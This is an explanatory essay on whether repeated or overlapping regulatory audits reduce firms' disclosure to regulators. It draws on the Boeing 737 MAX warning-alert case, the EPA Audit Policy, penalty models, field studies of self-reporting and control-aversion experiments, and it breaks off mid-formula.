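# Whether repeated regulatory audits reduce disclosure and cooperation by regulated firms

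## What the claim says and why it is hard to test

Regulators depend on firms to tell them facts that inspectors would miss, because an inspector sees only a sample of a factory's records on a given day and the people who run the factory see the rest of it all year. One worry about heavy oversight is that auditing a firm repeatedly, or sending several agencies to audit it, makes it disclose fewer of these facts. The standard economic theory of law enforcement suggests the opposite, because a firm that expects an inspector to find a fault gains little by hiding it. Researchers have gathered evidence on the question in fields including pollution control, tax and aviation, mostly while studying something else.

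In August 2017, Boeing had to decide whether to pass on a fact of this kind. Airlines had been flying its new 737 MAX for three months when the company's own tests showed that a cockpit warning, the AOA Disagree alert, did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert tells pilots that the two sensors measuring the angle of the wings against the oncoming air disagree. Boeing had made it standard on the MAX, but a 2015 software fix had tied it to an optional display that fewer than one in five of the planes carried. According to the House Transportation Committee majority's final report on the aircraft (2020), Boeing reviewed the fault internally, concluded that it did not affect safety and put off the repair until 2020. One employee wrote to a colleague that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing, and the company drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. Boeing told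 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aircraft makers, only after a Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. An FAA official put the delay at 13 months, according to Axios' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX safety issues before fatal Lion Air crash* (2019); by the committee's dates, it was at least 14.

It is debatable whether this was a fault worth reporting. Boeing held that the alert only supplemented other instruments, and the FAA later agreed that its absence did not make the aircraft unsafe. But the agency's acting head also wrote that an alert in the approved design had to work on every plane Boeing built. The people who accepted the delay included a Boeing "authorised representative", an employee whom the FAA allows to do certification work on its behalf.

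By contrast, Boeing disclosed a problem in April 2024. A worker in South Carolina noticed an irregularity in a test of the join between the wings and body of the 787 and told his manager. Boeing found that several people had skipped the test and recorded it as done (Johnson 2024, *Boeing faces new FAA probe after aircraft maker reports that workers falsified*). It told the FAA, which opened an investigation. Boeing had been under intense pressure since January, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. That scrutiny may have prompted the disclosure, but falsified records are also harder to dismiss than a warning light that the company considers harmless, and two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

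### Audits and kinds of disclosure

An audit is any examination of a firm's records, premises, systems or conduct by a body with a duty or right to check them. Safety inspections and bank supervisors' reviews therefore count, as well as checks of the accounts. Repeated audits are successive audits of a firm by the same body. Overlapping audits are audits of a firm by different bodies on the same or similar matters, such as when a national agency, a city and an insurer each inspect the same boiler.

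Disclosure takes several forms. One is required reporting, such as the yearly figures on toxic releases that American plants file with the government. Firms do the measuring themselves and can leave things out. *Improving Audit Mechanisms for Environmental Information Disclosure Programs* (Oestreich, 2012) reviews studies suggesting that up to a third of these plants fail to meet the reporting rules in a given year.

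A firm may also report its own violations. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines discovered that it had broken an FAA order to check some of its Boeing 737s for cracks, and it told an FAA inspector the next day. The inspector encouraged the airline to report the violation under a programme that waives penalties for firms that disclose their own violations. According to the OIG, the inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation, the inspector did not order the airline to ground the planes, which flew for nine more days.

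Near-miss reports cover events that could have caused harm but did not, often without any violation. Staff can also volunteer concerns informally during an inspection, as when an engineer asked about one pump adds that a different pump worries her more.

Voluntary disclosure is any information a firm gives a regulator without being specifically required to. Candour is how much a firm tells the regulator, as a share of what it knows that the regulator would want to know. Researchers can count required reports and self-reported violations because both leave a paper trail. An engineer's informal remark to a regulator leaves no record, and such remarks are the easiest thing for a firm to withhold if audits make its staff resentful. Researchers therefore have the least data on the kind of disclosure that people most worry audits will reduce.

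### Three claims and six mechanisms

People who say that auditing backfires may mean that more audits by the same body reduce what a firm discloses. They may instead mean that having several auditors reduces disclosure, even if the total number of visits stays the same. Four visits a year from one agency are a different burden from one visit each by four agencies with four sets of forms. Or they may have noticed that heavily audited firms disclose little, when distrust causes both by leading the regulator to audit more and the firm to disclose less.

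These claims call for different remedies. If frequent audits make firms disclose less, the regulator can audit less often. If the number of auditors is the cause, agencies can share their findings and audit as often as before. If distrust causes both the repeated audits and the firm's silence, cutting audits leaves the firm as silent as before and the regulator with less information of its own.

Some evidence suggests that trust matters apart from the number of audits. Brandy Aven, Lily Morse and colleagues combined a ten-year study of commercial banks and their audit partners with a survey of 198 accountants and an online simulation with 140 participants. According to the research summary *Study considers double-edged sword of trust in regulatory agencies' monitoring of firms*, auditors missed more infractions early in a relationship, when trust was low, and again late in it, when trust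 was high. The researchers think detection improves at first because firms give more information to auditors they know. If so, repeated audits by the same people could make a firm more open, at least for a while. But the study counted what auditors missed, and how much the firms held back is inferred from that count.

Six mechanisms could connect audits to disclosure, and they pull in different directions.

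- The threat of detection should raise disclosure, because a firm loses less by reporting a fault that an inspector would probably find anyway.
- The signal of distrust should lower it, because people who take a check as an accusation stop offering what nobody can make them give.
- Adaptation to what auditors look at should raise disclosure on the matters they check and lower it on everything else, as the firm moves its effort to where someone will look.
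- Overlap between auditors should mostly lower it, by using up staff time and leaving the firm unsure where a disclosure will end up, although another pair of eyes also makes a fault harder to hide.
- The use made of what firms disclose can push either way, up where a report earns leniency and a repair, down where it brings punishment or bad publicity.
- The conduct of inspectors can also push either way, since staff tell more to an inspector they find fair and competent than to one who seems to be hunting for mistakes.

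### Why the number of reports is a poor guide

Suppose that a regulator steps up its audits and the firm then reports fewer violations. That looks like a firm going quiet, but the count of reports is the product of two quantities:

reports = violations × share reported

If a firm commits 100 violations in a year, knows about all of them and reports 50%, it makes 50 reports. If it commits 80 violations after the extra audits and reports 60% of them, it makes 48. The number of reports has fallen even though the firm now reports a larger share of its violations. To keep making 50 reports, it would have had to report 62.5% of them. Likewise, a rise in reports may mean only that the firm is committing more violations.

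The example assumes that the firm knows about every violation. If it doesn't, the share of violations reported equals the share the firm finds multiplied by its candour, which is the share of found violations that it reports. The same 50 and 48 reports could come from a firm that found 60 of its 100 violations and reported 50, then searched harder, found 64 of its 80 and reported 48. The share of all violations reported still rises from 50% to 60%, but candour falls from 83% to 75%.

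Regulators often respond to a first violation with a warning and punish only the firms that ignore it. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, points out that this practice gives firms a reason to stay uninformed about the rules and to cooperate once they are caught.

A test of candour therefore needs a count of violations that does not come from the firm's own reports to the regulator. Other records sometimes provide one. Oestreich cites a comparison which found that the American semiconductor industry's figures in the toxic release register were significantly lower than those in other national databases. More often the independent count has to come from an audit, and regulators audit some firms more than others.

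### Which firms get audited

In Oestreich's example, Ontario's environment ministry could carry out about 5,000 inspections a year across at least 125,000 facilities, so some might go decades without one. A regulator that can inspect so few facilities chooses those where it expects problems. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) estimated how strongly one Indian environmental regulator targeted its inspections. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten.

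Comparing often-inspected plants with seldom-inspected ones then largely means comparing plants the regulator distrusts with plants it does not. If the distrusted plants disclosed less to begin with, the inspections will seem to have reduced their disclosure. Some enforcement schemes make this selection a formal rule by moving any firm caught in a violation into a group that faces tougher treatment in the next period.

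The bias can also run the other way, because disclosure can trigger scrutiny. Boeing's report on the 787, for example, led to an FAA investigation. In a dataset of such cases, disclosure and scrutiny would rise together, and a careless analyst would conclude that scrutiny makes firms more open.

### What the research designs can show

Random audits deal with selection best, because chance decides which firms the regulator checks. Telle helped the Norwegian Environmental Protection Agency set up such an experiment in 2007. The agency had a list of about 2,000 importers of goods likely to contain hazardous substances and knew little about how well they complied. It randomly chose some for a visit from an official, who filled in a form, and others for a self-audit, in which the firm filled in the same form and posted it back. Officials found at least one violation at 54% of the firms they visited,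 while 30% of the self-audited firms reported one. Since violations should have been equally common in both groups, the self-audits revealed only slightly more than half of the offending firms.

This comparison is about as close as field research comes to measuring the share of problems that firms report, but it does not fully measure candour. The firms had to return the form, so nothing in it was voluntary disclosure. An official may notice a problem that the firm had missed, and Telle accepts that some of the omissions may reflect ignorance of the rules. This kind of comparison also cannot detect a fault that inspectors would miss too, which was the situation at Boeing.

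Random assignment also has a limitation: it estimates how an audit affects a typical firm, and firms that are audited repeatedly are seldom typical. Duflo and colleagues had the Indian regulator double its inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random, and compliance at those plants rose only slightly. The random visits caught fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself, and the researchers calculated that a chosen inspection cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

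When one state changes its audit law and its neighbour does not, researchers can compare reports from both states before and after the change. But legislators tend to change several things at once. A law that raises the chance of an audit may also alter the penalties or the definition of a reportable event, so the number of reports can jump even if firms are no more candid.

Matched comparisons pair each audited firm with an unaudited one of similar size, industry and past record. They are weaker evidence because they account only for differences recorded in the data, which usually don't include a regulator's reasons for distrusting a firm, such as a tip from a former employee or an evasive answer on the phone.

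Laboratory games measure candour better than other methods do, but they provide the weakest evidence about firms. The experimenter assigns each participant an income or a number of violations to declare, and so knows exactly what a truthful participant would report. Field researchers never have this information. The experimenter can also change one feature of the audits at a time. But participants play for modest sums, and they have no licence to lose and no lawyer advising them to say nothing. Telle warns that such an artificial setting may miss important parts of the real setting.

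Most field studies don't measure disclosure or cooperation directly. They record whether firms comply, or how much pollution or income they report, so any effect on candour has to be inferred. In Telle's follow-up, 26% of firms that the agency had audited the year before had a violation, against 41% of the others. Telle interprets the gap as specific deterrence, the effect of an audit on the audited firm's later conduct, both there and in the journal version, *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle 2013). But 420 of the 534 audits were self-audits, so some of the improvement could come from firms that had seen the form once and learned to admit less on it. Adjusting for the type of audit only narrows the gap from 15 percentage points to 13, but it cannot show whether firms violated less or admitted less. A comparison limited to on-site visits could, but the agency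 made only 114 of those in three years.

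## How the threat of inspection prompts firms to disclose

The argument that audits make firms more open rests on a comparison of two penalties, which the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell set out in 1994. A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a reduced penalty, r, for certain. Or it can stay silent and pay the full penalty, F, only if the regulator finds the violation, which happens with probability p. A firm that cares only about its average cost discloses when

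r < p × F

Suppose a firm faces a penalty of $1,000,000 if the regulator finds a violation, but only $200,000 if the firm reports it first. If the regulator has a 30% chance of finding the violation, staying silent costs the firm $300,000 on average, so reporting saves it $100,000. At a 10% chance, staying silent costs only $100,000 on average, so the firm doesn't report. The firm starts to report when the chance reaches about 20%, or somewhat less if it is risk-averse.

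Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in making enforcement cheaper. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) explains that they showed a regulator can offer the discount without weakening deterrence if it sets r equal to the penalty the firm would expect if it stayed silent. With p at 30%, that means a reduced penalty of $300,000. A firm that would have to spend $400,000 to comply breaks the rule with or without the offer, and a firm that could comply for $200,000 complies either way, but the regulator no longer has to inspect the firms that report themselves. A larger discount would weaken deterrence. If r drops to $200,000, a firm that could comply for $250,000 finds it cheaper to break the rule and confess.

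The probability p in the formula is the chance that inspectors find a particular fault, which is lower than the chance that they visit. If inspectors visit 60% of plants each year and would notice the fault on half their visits, p is 30%. Visiting every plant raises it to 50%. But if they would notice the fault on only one visit in 20, the same increase in visits raises p from 3% to 5%, and the firm in the example stays silent at either level. More inspections therefore encourage firms to disclose faults that inspectors are fairly good at finding, but give them much less reason to disclose a fault like Boeing's disconnected warning light. Even for visible faults, more inspections eventually stop affecting disclosure, because a firm that already discloses when p is 30% also discloses when it is 60%.

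The model assumes that firms know about their violations, but finding them can take extensive monitoring. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives the example of Occidental Petroleum, which had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks at its Texas facilities and had between 4 million and 7 million data points to analyse. Such a search also creates evidence, which an unhappy employee may leak or a court may order the firm to produce. Some firms may therefore prefer not to look for violations, because looking can raise the chance that a regulator learns of them.

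A firm can also fix a problem without disclosing it. In Stafford's model, a plant that has cleaned up an accidental spill no longer risks being caught for it, so even a reduced fine is not worth paying. The plant reports the spill only if doing so gets it off the regulator's list of closely watched sites. If she is right, the threat of inspection gives firms more reason to fix a problem than to disclose it.

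### The reward can disappear once an audit begins

Regulators usually give credit only to firms that found the violation on their own. Under the main American programme, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a firm cannot earn the discount once the agency has announced an inspection or investigation, so the penalty for confessing rises from r to F. Even if the inspectors have a 90% chance of finding the violation, a firm would pay $900,000 on average if it stayed silent and $1,000,000 if it confessed. (Lying to the inspectors is a separate offence, but the firm can volunteer nothing.) The prospect of an audit thus encourages disclosure until the audit is announced, after which the audit itself can discourage it.

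The EPA's current wording is vaguer and possibly stricter. A firm must disclose before the agency or another regulator "would likely have identified the violation" from its own investigation or a third party's information. A firm under almost continuous examination would have trouble showing that it met this condition. It may also be ineligible because of repeat violations, if it has had the same or a closely related violation at the same site in the past three years. And it gets no credit for violations it discovers through monitoring required by law or a settlement, which may be most of the monitoring at a heavily regulated plant.

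### The Coors fine and the Audit Policy

The EPA began urging firms to check their own compliance in the 1980s and recommended the practice in a 1986 policy statement. Firms worried about what regulators would do with the results, and a case in Colorado gave them good reason to worry.

Coors, the brewer, spent $1 million studying the air pollution from its beer-making. EPA guidance at the time described brewing emissions of volatile organic compounds, which contribute to smog, as "negligible". A Californian report estimated them at 42.6 tons a year for a brewery of about Coors's size. Coors found that it was emitting nearly 850 tons and told the state. In July 1993 the Colorado Department of Health fined it $1.05 million, the largest air pollution fine the department had ever levied. A later settlement cut the fine to $237,000 and committed Coors to spending millions on pollution controls,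 according to *Moving Beyond the Body Count and Toward Compliance*, a 1995 note in the Vermont Law Review.

Executives and local newspapers concluded that companies are punished for honesty. The department's officials disagreed, saying they had long suspected the brewery of excess emissions and had issued its 1990 and 1991 permits on the understanding that Coors would study the emissions, so the disclosure had not really been voluntary. According to the note, this hardly matters, because firms act on what they believe regulators do. In a survey of Indiana manufacturers, 66% of respondents feared that regulators would use the results of voluntary reviews against them. But surveys of state attorneys general found only one case of this, and 65% of the general counsel in another survey said their companies had a programme for checking environmental compliance. The fear evidently did not stop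 most large companies from checking, although it may have made them less thorough or less willing to share what they found.

States responded with two legal protections. Immunity protects a firm from penalties for what it discloses, while privilege keeps its internal audit documents out of evidence. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993. The EPA called the two protections "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory powers from states whose protections it considered too broad.

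Its own answer, in December 1995, was the Audit Policy, which it revised in 2000. The audits in the name are the firm's own. A penalty under American environmental law typically has two parts, one for the gravity of the violation and one to recover what the firm saved by not complying. The policy waives the whole of the gravity part for a firm that

- discovers the violation through a systematic internal review;
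- reports it within 21 days (10 days before the revision);
- corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent a recurrence;
- cooperates with the agency.

The firm must also have discovered the violation independently and voluntarily and must meet the condition on repeat violations. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. If the firm found the problem without a systematic review, the EPA reduces the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness by 75%. It can still collect what the firm saved by not complying, so that firms don't profit from deliberately breaking a rule and disclosing it later.

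### Whether inspected firms report themselves more

*Coerced Confessions* (Toffel and Short, 2008) is the study that bears most directly on the theory. Toffel and Short compiled a comprehensive data set on the Audit Policy and examined which facilities had used it. Facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, lists these measures as an inspection, an enforcement action, or an EPA initiative that had singled the facility out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

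The targeted initiatives come closest to the situation in the formula. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) describes one in which the EPA wrote to small steel mills, inviting them to report violations "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections of minimills". The letter raised the mills' estimate of p while they could still get the discount. A surprise inspection also raises a firm's estimate of p, but too late for it to get the discount, at least for the violations the inspectors have come to look for.

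Disclosure was still rare among the roughly 631,000 American hazardous waste facilities that Stafford studied. Only 3% of them had an inspection in 2001, and almost 90% had gone five years without one. She matched 325 of the facilities, or about 5 in every 10,000, to the EPA's list of firms that disclosed a violation that year. Regulators caught violations at roughly 20 times as many facilities.

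Facilities with more inspections over the previous five years were more likely to disclose. This fits the theory fairly well, because a facility that expects no inspector has little reason to disclose. For a typical facility, the chance of disclosing in a year was 0.02%, and having had at least one inspection in the previous five years added about 0.02 percentage points, which roughly doubled the chance but left it tiny. An inspection in 2001 itself made no clear difference.

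Stafford also found that states that made more repeat visits to the facilities they inspected had fewer disclosures, after allowing for their total number of inspections. She included this measure because repeat visits leave fewer inspectors for other facilities. If that explains the result, regulators would get more disclosures by spreading their visits across more facilities. However, the effect was small, and it disappeared when she looked only at the facilities producing the most waste.

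Stafford also found that sites that treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste, which are among the most heavily inspected and regulated, disclosed less than other facilities with similar characteristics. She suggests that close supervision leaves them fewer accidental violations to discover. The rule against credit for legally required monitoring may also contribute. Resentment of constant inspection would produce the same pattern, and her data cannot rule it out.

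Selection could also explain part of Stafford's result, since the plants that regulators choose to inspect probably have more violations to disclose. Stafford had no independent count of violations and warns that this limits the conclusions she can draw about disclosure. However, a plant's record of detected violations had no clear relation to whether it disclosed. If inspected plants disclosed more only because they violated more, we would expect that record to predict disclosure.

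A 2006 study avoids this problem by looking only at companies with something to report. It compared 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 chosen at random from the thousands that the EPA had caught breaking federal environmental law in the same period. Inspections and enforcement actions had no detectable effect on which group a company fell into. Its conclusion was that regulators can do little to increase self-policing.

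But using companies that the EPA had caught as the comparison group creates a different bias, because regulators mostly catch the companies they inspect. If half of 1,000 violators are inspected, and an inspection doubles the chance of disclosure from 2% to 4%, then 20 of the 30 disclosers will have been inspected. That is two-thirds, compared with half of all violators and nearly all of those caught by inspectors. A researcher who used the caught firms for comparison would miss the effect, or even conclude that inspections discourage disclosure. Counting only earlier inspections would reduce the bias but not remove it, since regulators tend to return to the same places. Most facilities in Stafford's comparison group, by contrast, had been neither inspected nor caught.

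The 2006 comparison also covered whole companies, while Stafford, Toffel and Short studied individual facilities. A visit to one plant may change how its manager behaves without making much difference to a company with 50 other plants.

Toffel and Short describe a 2005 study by Paul Stretesky and Jackie Gabriel that also compared companies that disclosed violations with companies that were caught, this time under the Clean Air Act. Companies were more likely to disclose if regulators inspected often in their industry and region. This supports the idea that firms respond to the general risk of getting caught, which a comparison of their own inspection records could easily miss. The evidence favours the view that inspections do increase disclosure under this policy, though from a very low base. There is much weaker evidence on whether a fifth inspection has any effect beyond that of the first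 four.

### Immunity, privilege and the cost of confessing

A firm's decision to disclose should also depend on what it stands to lose by disclosing, and state laws offer a partial test of this. *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that immunity laws increase disclosure and none that privilege laws do, and Stafford found the same. In her study, an immunity law raised a typical facility's chance of disclosing by about 0.02 percentage points, about as much as an inspection in the past five years did.

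The theory predicts this difference. Immunity directly lowers r. Privilege makes it safer for a firm to search for violations but leaves the penalty for reporting them unchanged, so a firm can use it to find and fix violations without disclosing them. Privilege could still have benefits that a count of disclosures would not measure.

However, the comparison rests on limited variation between states. In August 2001, 20 states had both kinds of law, five had only privilege and one, Rhode Island, had only immunity, so researchers can hardly observe immunity on its own. The immunity effect was also no longer statistically significant when Stafford restricted her sample to large waste producers.

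In financial reporting, official pressure seems to have the opposite effect. Pfarrer and colleagues studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily restated their earnings, correcting accounts they had already published. Companies were more likely to restate in response to informal pressure from others in their industry and less likely to do so in response to formal regulatory sanctions. One possible explanation is that companies are not promised leniency for restating, so when they see a regulator punish misreporting, they may learn more about the penalty for confessing than about the risk of being caught. The study concerns sanctions, not inspections, so it does not contradict the evidence on the Audit Policy, but it is a reason not to expect the same results where disclosure is not rewarded.

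### Why most disclosures are minor

The EPA used to promote its policy by citing the number of disclosures. By October 1999, it said, about 670 organisations had reported actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined the reports and found that, of 600 violations highlighted in one agency newsletter, 511 came from a single telephone company, GTE. It had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. The other 89 violations were missing spill plans for diesel fuel.

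To see whether GTE was typical, they compared 137 Audit Policy cases, containing about 3,400 violations, with the violations that the EPA had found by its usual methods between 1994 and 1999. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of the others. A missing report can be serious if firefighters need to know what is stored in a burning building, so the comparison also covered the fines that the EPA would have imposed before any discount. The fines also suggested that the disclosed violations were less severe, although the EPA's records lacked a fine for about half of the cases found by its usual methods.

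The policy forgives only the gravity part of the penalty, which would lead firms to disclose mainly small violations even if they were not trying to hide large ones, though they may be doing that too. Suppose a factory has avoided buying a filter and faces a penalty of $200,000 for gravity plus $800,000 for the money it saved. Disclosure removes the $200,000 but leaves the factory paying $800,000 for certain, which is worthwhile only if the chance of detection exceeds 80%. A factory that forgot to file a form might face the same $200,000 for gravity but have saved only $5,000, so it should disclose if the chance of detection is above about 2.4%. As Stafford notes, the policy is most attractive where the saving is a small part of the fine. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, which removes some of the worst cases.

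A regulator that measures firms' openness by counting their disclosures will overestimate it. An agency could receive 511 reports about batteries and still know nothing about the emissions its inspectors most want to find.

### What happens after a disclosure

Firms that report themselves also hope to be inspected less often. The EPA has never promised this, and in the 1980s it said that any such agreement would be "fraught with legal and policy obstacles". Stafford nevertheless found that disclosing in 2001 cut a facility's chance of being inspected in 2002 by four-fifths on average, and by even more for a typical facility of each type. She estimated the chances of disclosure and inspection together to account for regulators already watching some facilities more closely than others.

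| Facilities | Chance of inspection without a disclosure | With a disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No detected violations in five years | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one detected violation | 15.33% | 0.08% |

Facilities with poor records therefore had the most to gain. A plant could report a missing form and use the resulting "enforcement holiday", as Stafford calls it, to commit more serious violations. Her results show that this opportunity exists but don't show that plants have taken it. She doubts that it matters much in practice because so few facilities disclose, but she expects the problem to grow if more firms learn of the reward.

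The holiday also weakens the incentive that produced the disclosure. Under the inequality, a plant whose chance of inspection has dropped from 15% to below 0.1% has almost no reason to report the next violation it finds. Regulators who want a firm to keep disclosing have to maintain some risk of inspection.

Whether firms that disclose deserve lighter treatment depends on how they behave afterward. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Those that committed to self-policing went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. When the researchers split the sample by past compliance, both effects were significant only among facilities with good records. The published version, Toffel and Short (2011), which has the same title, concludes more broadly that self-policing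 firms improved and that the reduced scrutiny was warranted.

This conflicts with Stafford's finding that poor compliers got the biggest reward. The two studies cover different laws, and air pollution inspectors may be harder to impress than hazardous waste inspectors. Stafford's estimate for poor compliers also depends on few cases. Her averages imply that between 100 and 170 of the 325 disclosers had a poor record. If Toffel and Short are right about the Clean Air Act, regulators there were good at telling sincere disclosures from tactical ones, mostly by looking at the firm's history, which requires having inspected the firm before.

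### The Audit Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Audit Policy remains in force. Since 2015 firms have submitted most disclosures through an online system called eDisclosure, which handled about 545 a year by 2018, according to Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018). More than half concerned the emergency planning law, under which plants report the hazardous chemicals they hold, so most disclosures still seem to be about paperwork.

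The online system settles some routine cases quickly. For most other types of violation, including everything outside the chemical reporting laws, the firm receives only an acknowledgement, and the EPA doesn't decide whether the firm qualifies for a reduced penalty unless it considers enforcement. The firm must therefore weigh the risk of detection against an unknown r.

Prosecutors add to the uncertainty. In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-disclosure for almost all corporate crime. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Department Of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (2026), a company that reports an environmental crime only to a regulator will generally not qualify for leniency, but may in appropriate circumstances. The department's environmental division had previously ruled out credit for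 such reports unless the company promptly told prosecutors too.

The larger change is in enforcement. Mondaq's *EPA Puts Compliance First* (2026) describes a December 2025 memo that told EPA staff to begin every inspection by asking how the firm could comply most quickly and cheaply, and no longer to treat formal enforcement as the default response. Lawyers have presented this as a good time to disclose violations. Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities*, for example, urges Tennessee companies to disclose while the agency's approach lasts. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reports that critics fear the agency's retreat from guarding clean air and water will have lasting effects on public health.

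A more lenient regulator lowers the cost of both disclosure and silence. If the chance of a penalty in the opening example falls from 30% to 15%, silence costs $150,000 on average, and the firm stops reporting unless the reduced penalty for disclosing falls below that. The EPA has little room to offer more, because the Audit Policy already waives the entire gravity part of the penalty for firms that meet its conditions. The formula suggests that disclosures will fall if firms come to believe that enforcement has weakened substantially. They might rise for a while if firms expect a tougher administration to follow and want to settle old violations first.

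## How being checked can weaken the willingness to cooperate

Kaplow and Shavell compare penalties as if a firm were a single person making a calculation. The engineer who volunteers a worry about a second pump makes no such calculation. She wouldn't be penalised for keeping quiet and probably gains nothing by speaking. She speaks because she thinks it is right, or because she likes the inspector and sees the two of them as working on the same problem. Some economists and psychologists think that checking people weakens motives like these.

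The argument is that when someone with authority over an engineer chooses to check on her, she concludes that he doesn't trust her or that he has taken away a decision that used to be hers. She then keeps doing what the check can force her to do and stops doing the rest. An inspector can demand the maintenance log of a pump he knows about, but he can't demand that she tell him about a worry he has never heard of. Candour consists largely of volunteering things an inspector can't demand, so it would be among the first things to suffer.

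Economists use the term "crowding out" when a person's own motive to do something weakens because others enforce it or pay for it. Control aversion, a narrower idea, means doing less for someone because that person has chosen to control you.

### The game with a minimum transfer

Most of the evidence on control aversion comes from a game that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published in 2006. Two participants, a principal and an agent, play it once, anonymously. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal first chooses whether to impose a minimum transfer. The agent then decides how many points to give the principal, and the experimenters double that amount. A selfish agent gives nothing if there is no minimum and exactly the minimum if there is one, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose one.

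Suppose the minimum is 10 and the agent would give 30 if left free. He would keep 90 points and the principal would get 60. If she imposes the minimum and he gives exactly 10 because he takes offence, he keeps 110 and she gets 20, which is 40 fewer than if she had left him free. With a selfish agent, the same minimum would have raised her payoff from 0 to 20.

The principal doesn't know which kind of agent she has. If a share s of agents are selfish and all the others react like the offended one, a minimum of m pays off on average when

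m × s > (30 − m) × (1 − s)

which simplifies to s > (30 − m) / 30. With a minimum of 10, more than two-thirds of agents would have to be selfish for control to pay. With a minimum of 5 it would take more than five-sixths, and with a minimum of 20 only a third.

Falk and Kosfeld tested each of the three minimums on a different group of participants. Each agent stated how much he would give with no minimum and how much he would give if the minimum were imposed.

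| Minimum | Average transfer, agent free | Average transfer, minimum imposed | Principal's average payoff, agent free | Principal's average payoff, minimum imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 | 35.0 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 53.4 | 50.8 |

Weak control left the principal worse off than either strong control or none. She earned about 50 points with no minimum, half that with the weakest minimum, and about 50 again with the strongest. Most of the agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

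If inspections work in a similar way, extra visits should do the most harm when faults are hard to detect. They raise the chance of finding a subtle fault much less than the chance of finding an obvious one, but staff would presumably resent the visits just as much. The greater threat of detection could outweigh that resentment for obvious faults, but the threat hardly increases for subtle ones.

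### Smaller effects in later experiments

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions of the game four times, with 476 students in all. They largely confirmed that some agents respond to control by giving less than they otherwise would. But this loss was usually too small to cancel out what principals gained by controlling selfish agents. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this replication and records its outcome as mixed.

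Ziegelmeyer and his colleagues also gave their students a questionnaire from the original research, which asked how motivated they would be in various imaginary workplaces. The students claimed to dislike control about as much as Falk and Kosfeld's participants had, even though they acted on that dislike less. To find out why, the researchers ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they did. With no money at stake, the hidden costs of control clearly exceeded its benefits.

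This result suggests that people overstate how they would react, which casts doubt on surveys in which managers complain that inspections destroy goodwill. It may also be a reason to worry about the engineer, because her salary doesn't depend on whether she mentions the second pump. Like the participants on a flat fee, she can show her annoyance by saying nothing and lose no money.

Two other experiments reran versions of the game at the University of Mannheim. *Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) used the minimum of 10 and measured two effects of control separately. Forcing selfish agents up to the minimum raised the average transfer by 8.31 points, while the reaction of the other agents lowered it by 6.88. The net gain of 1.43 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 37% of agents gave less when controlled, so the 6.88-point reduction came from a minority.

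The second experiment, in *Incentives and Group Identity* (Masella, Meier and Zahn, 2012), had 128 participants. Agents had 24 points, and the minimum transfer was 1 point, a very weak requirement chosen because it was likely to backfire. Imposing this minimum cut the average transfer from 4.8 points to 3.7, or by 23%. The equivalent minimum in the original study, 5 points out of 120, had cut the average transfer by 51%.

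Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) point out that studies in different countries have found different shares of control-averse people, and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people react to control. It seems fairly certain that control makes some people less willing to cooperate. Whether this loss outweighs the benefit of control depends on how much the control can force people to do, and probably on who the participants are.

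### When people accept control

Companies that monitor their employees' email usually explain why. Schnedler and Vadovic quote Verizon's code of conduct, which presents monitoring as a general policy that protects staff and company property. They suspected that people accept control more readily when it isn't aimed at them personally and when it protects something that belongs to the person in control.

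They tested each reason with a variation on the game. In the first, the principal had a 50% chance of being paired with a computer program that always gave as little as possible, and she had to decide on the minimum without knowing whether her partner was the program or a person. A human agent could therefore think the minimum was meant for the program. Only 9% of agents gave less when controlled, compared with 37% in the ordinary game, and the hidden cost fell from 6.88 points to 2.06 and was no longer statistically significant.

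In the second variation, the principal started with 20 points and the agent with 110, and the agent could either give points to the principal or take them from her. The minimum only stopped him from taking. The possible divisions of the money were the same as in the ordinary game, but only 11% of agents gave less under control. Principals seem to have anticipated this. They imposed the minimum in 23 of 33 cases in the ordinary game, 32 of 33 when there might be a computer, and 32 of 36 when the agent could take from them.

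Schnedler and Vadovic explain these results with a model in which agents feel guilty about giving less than the principal expects. If the agent thinks she expects μ points and gives a smaller amount x, his satisfaction is

(120 − x) − θ × 2(μ − x)

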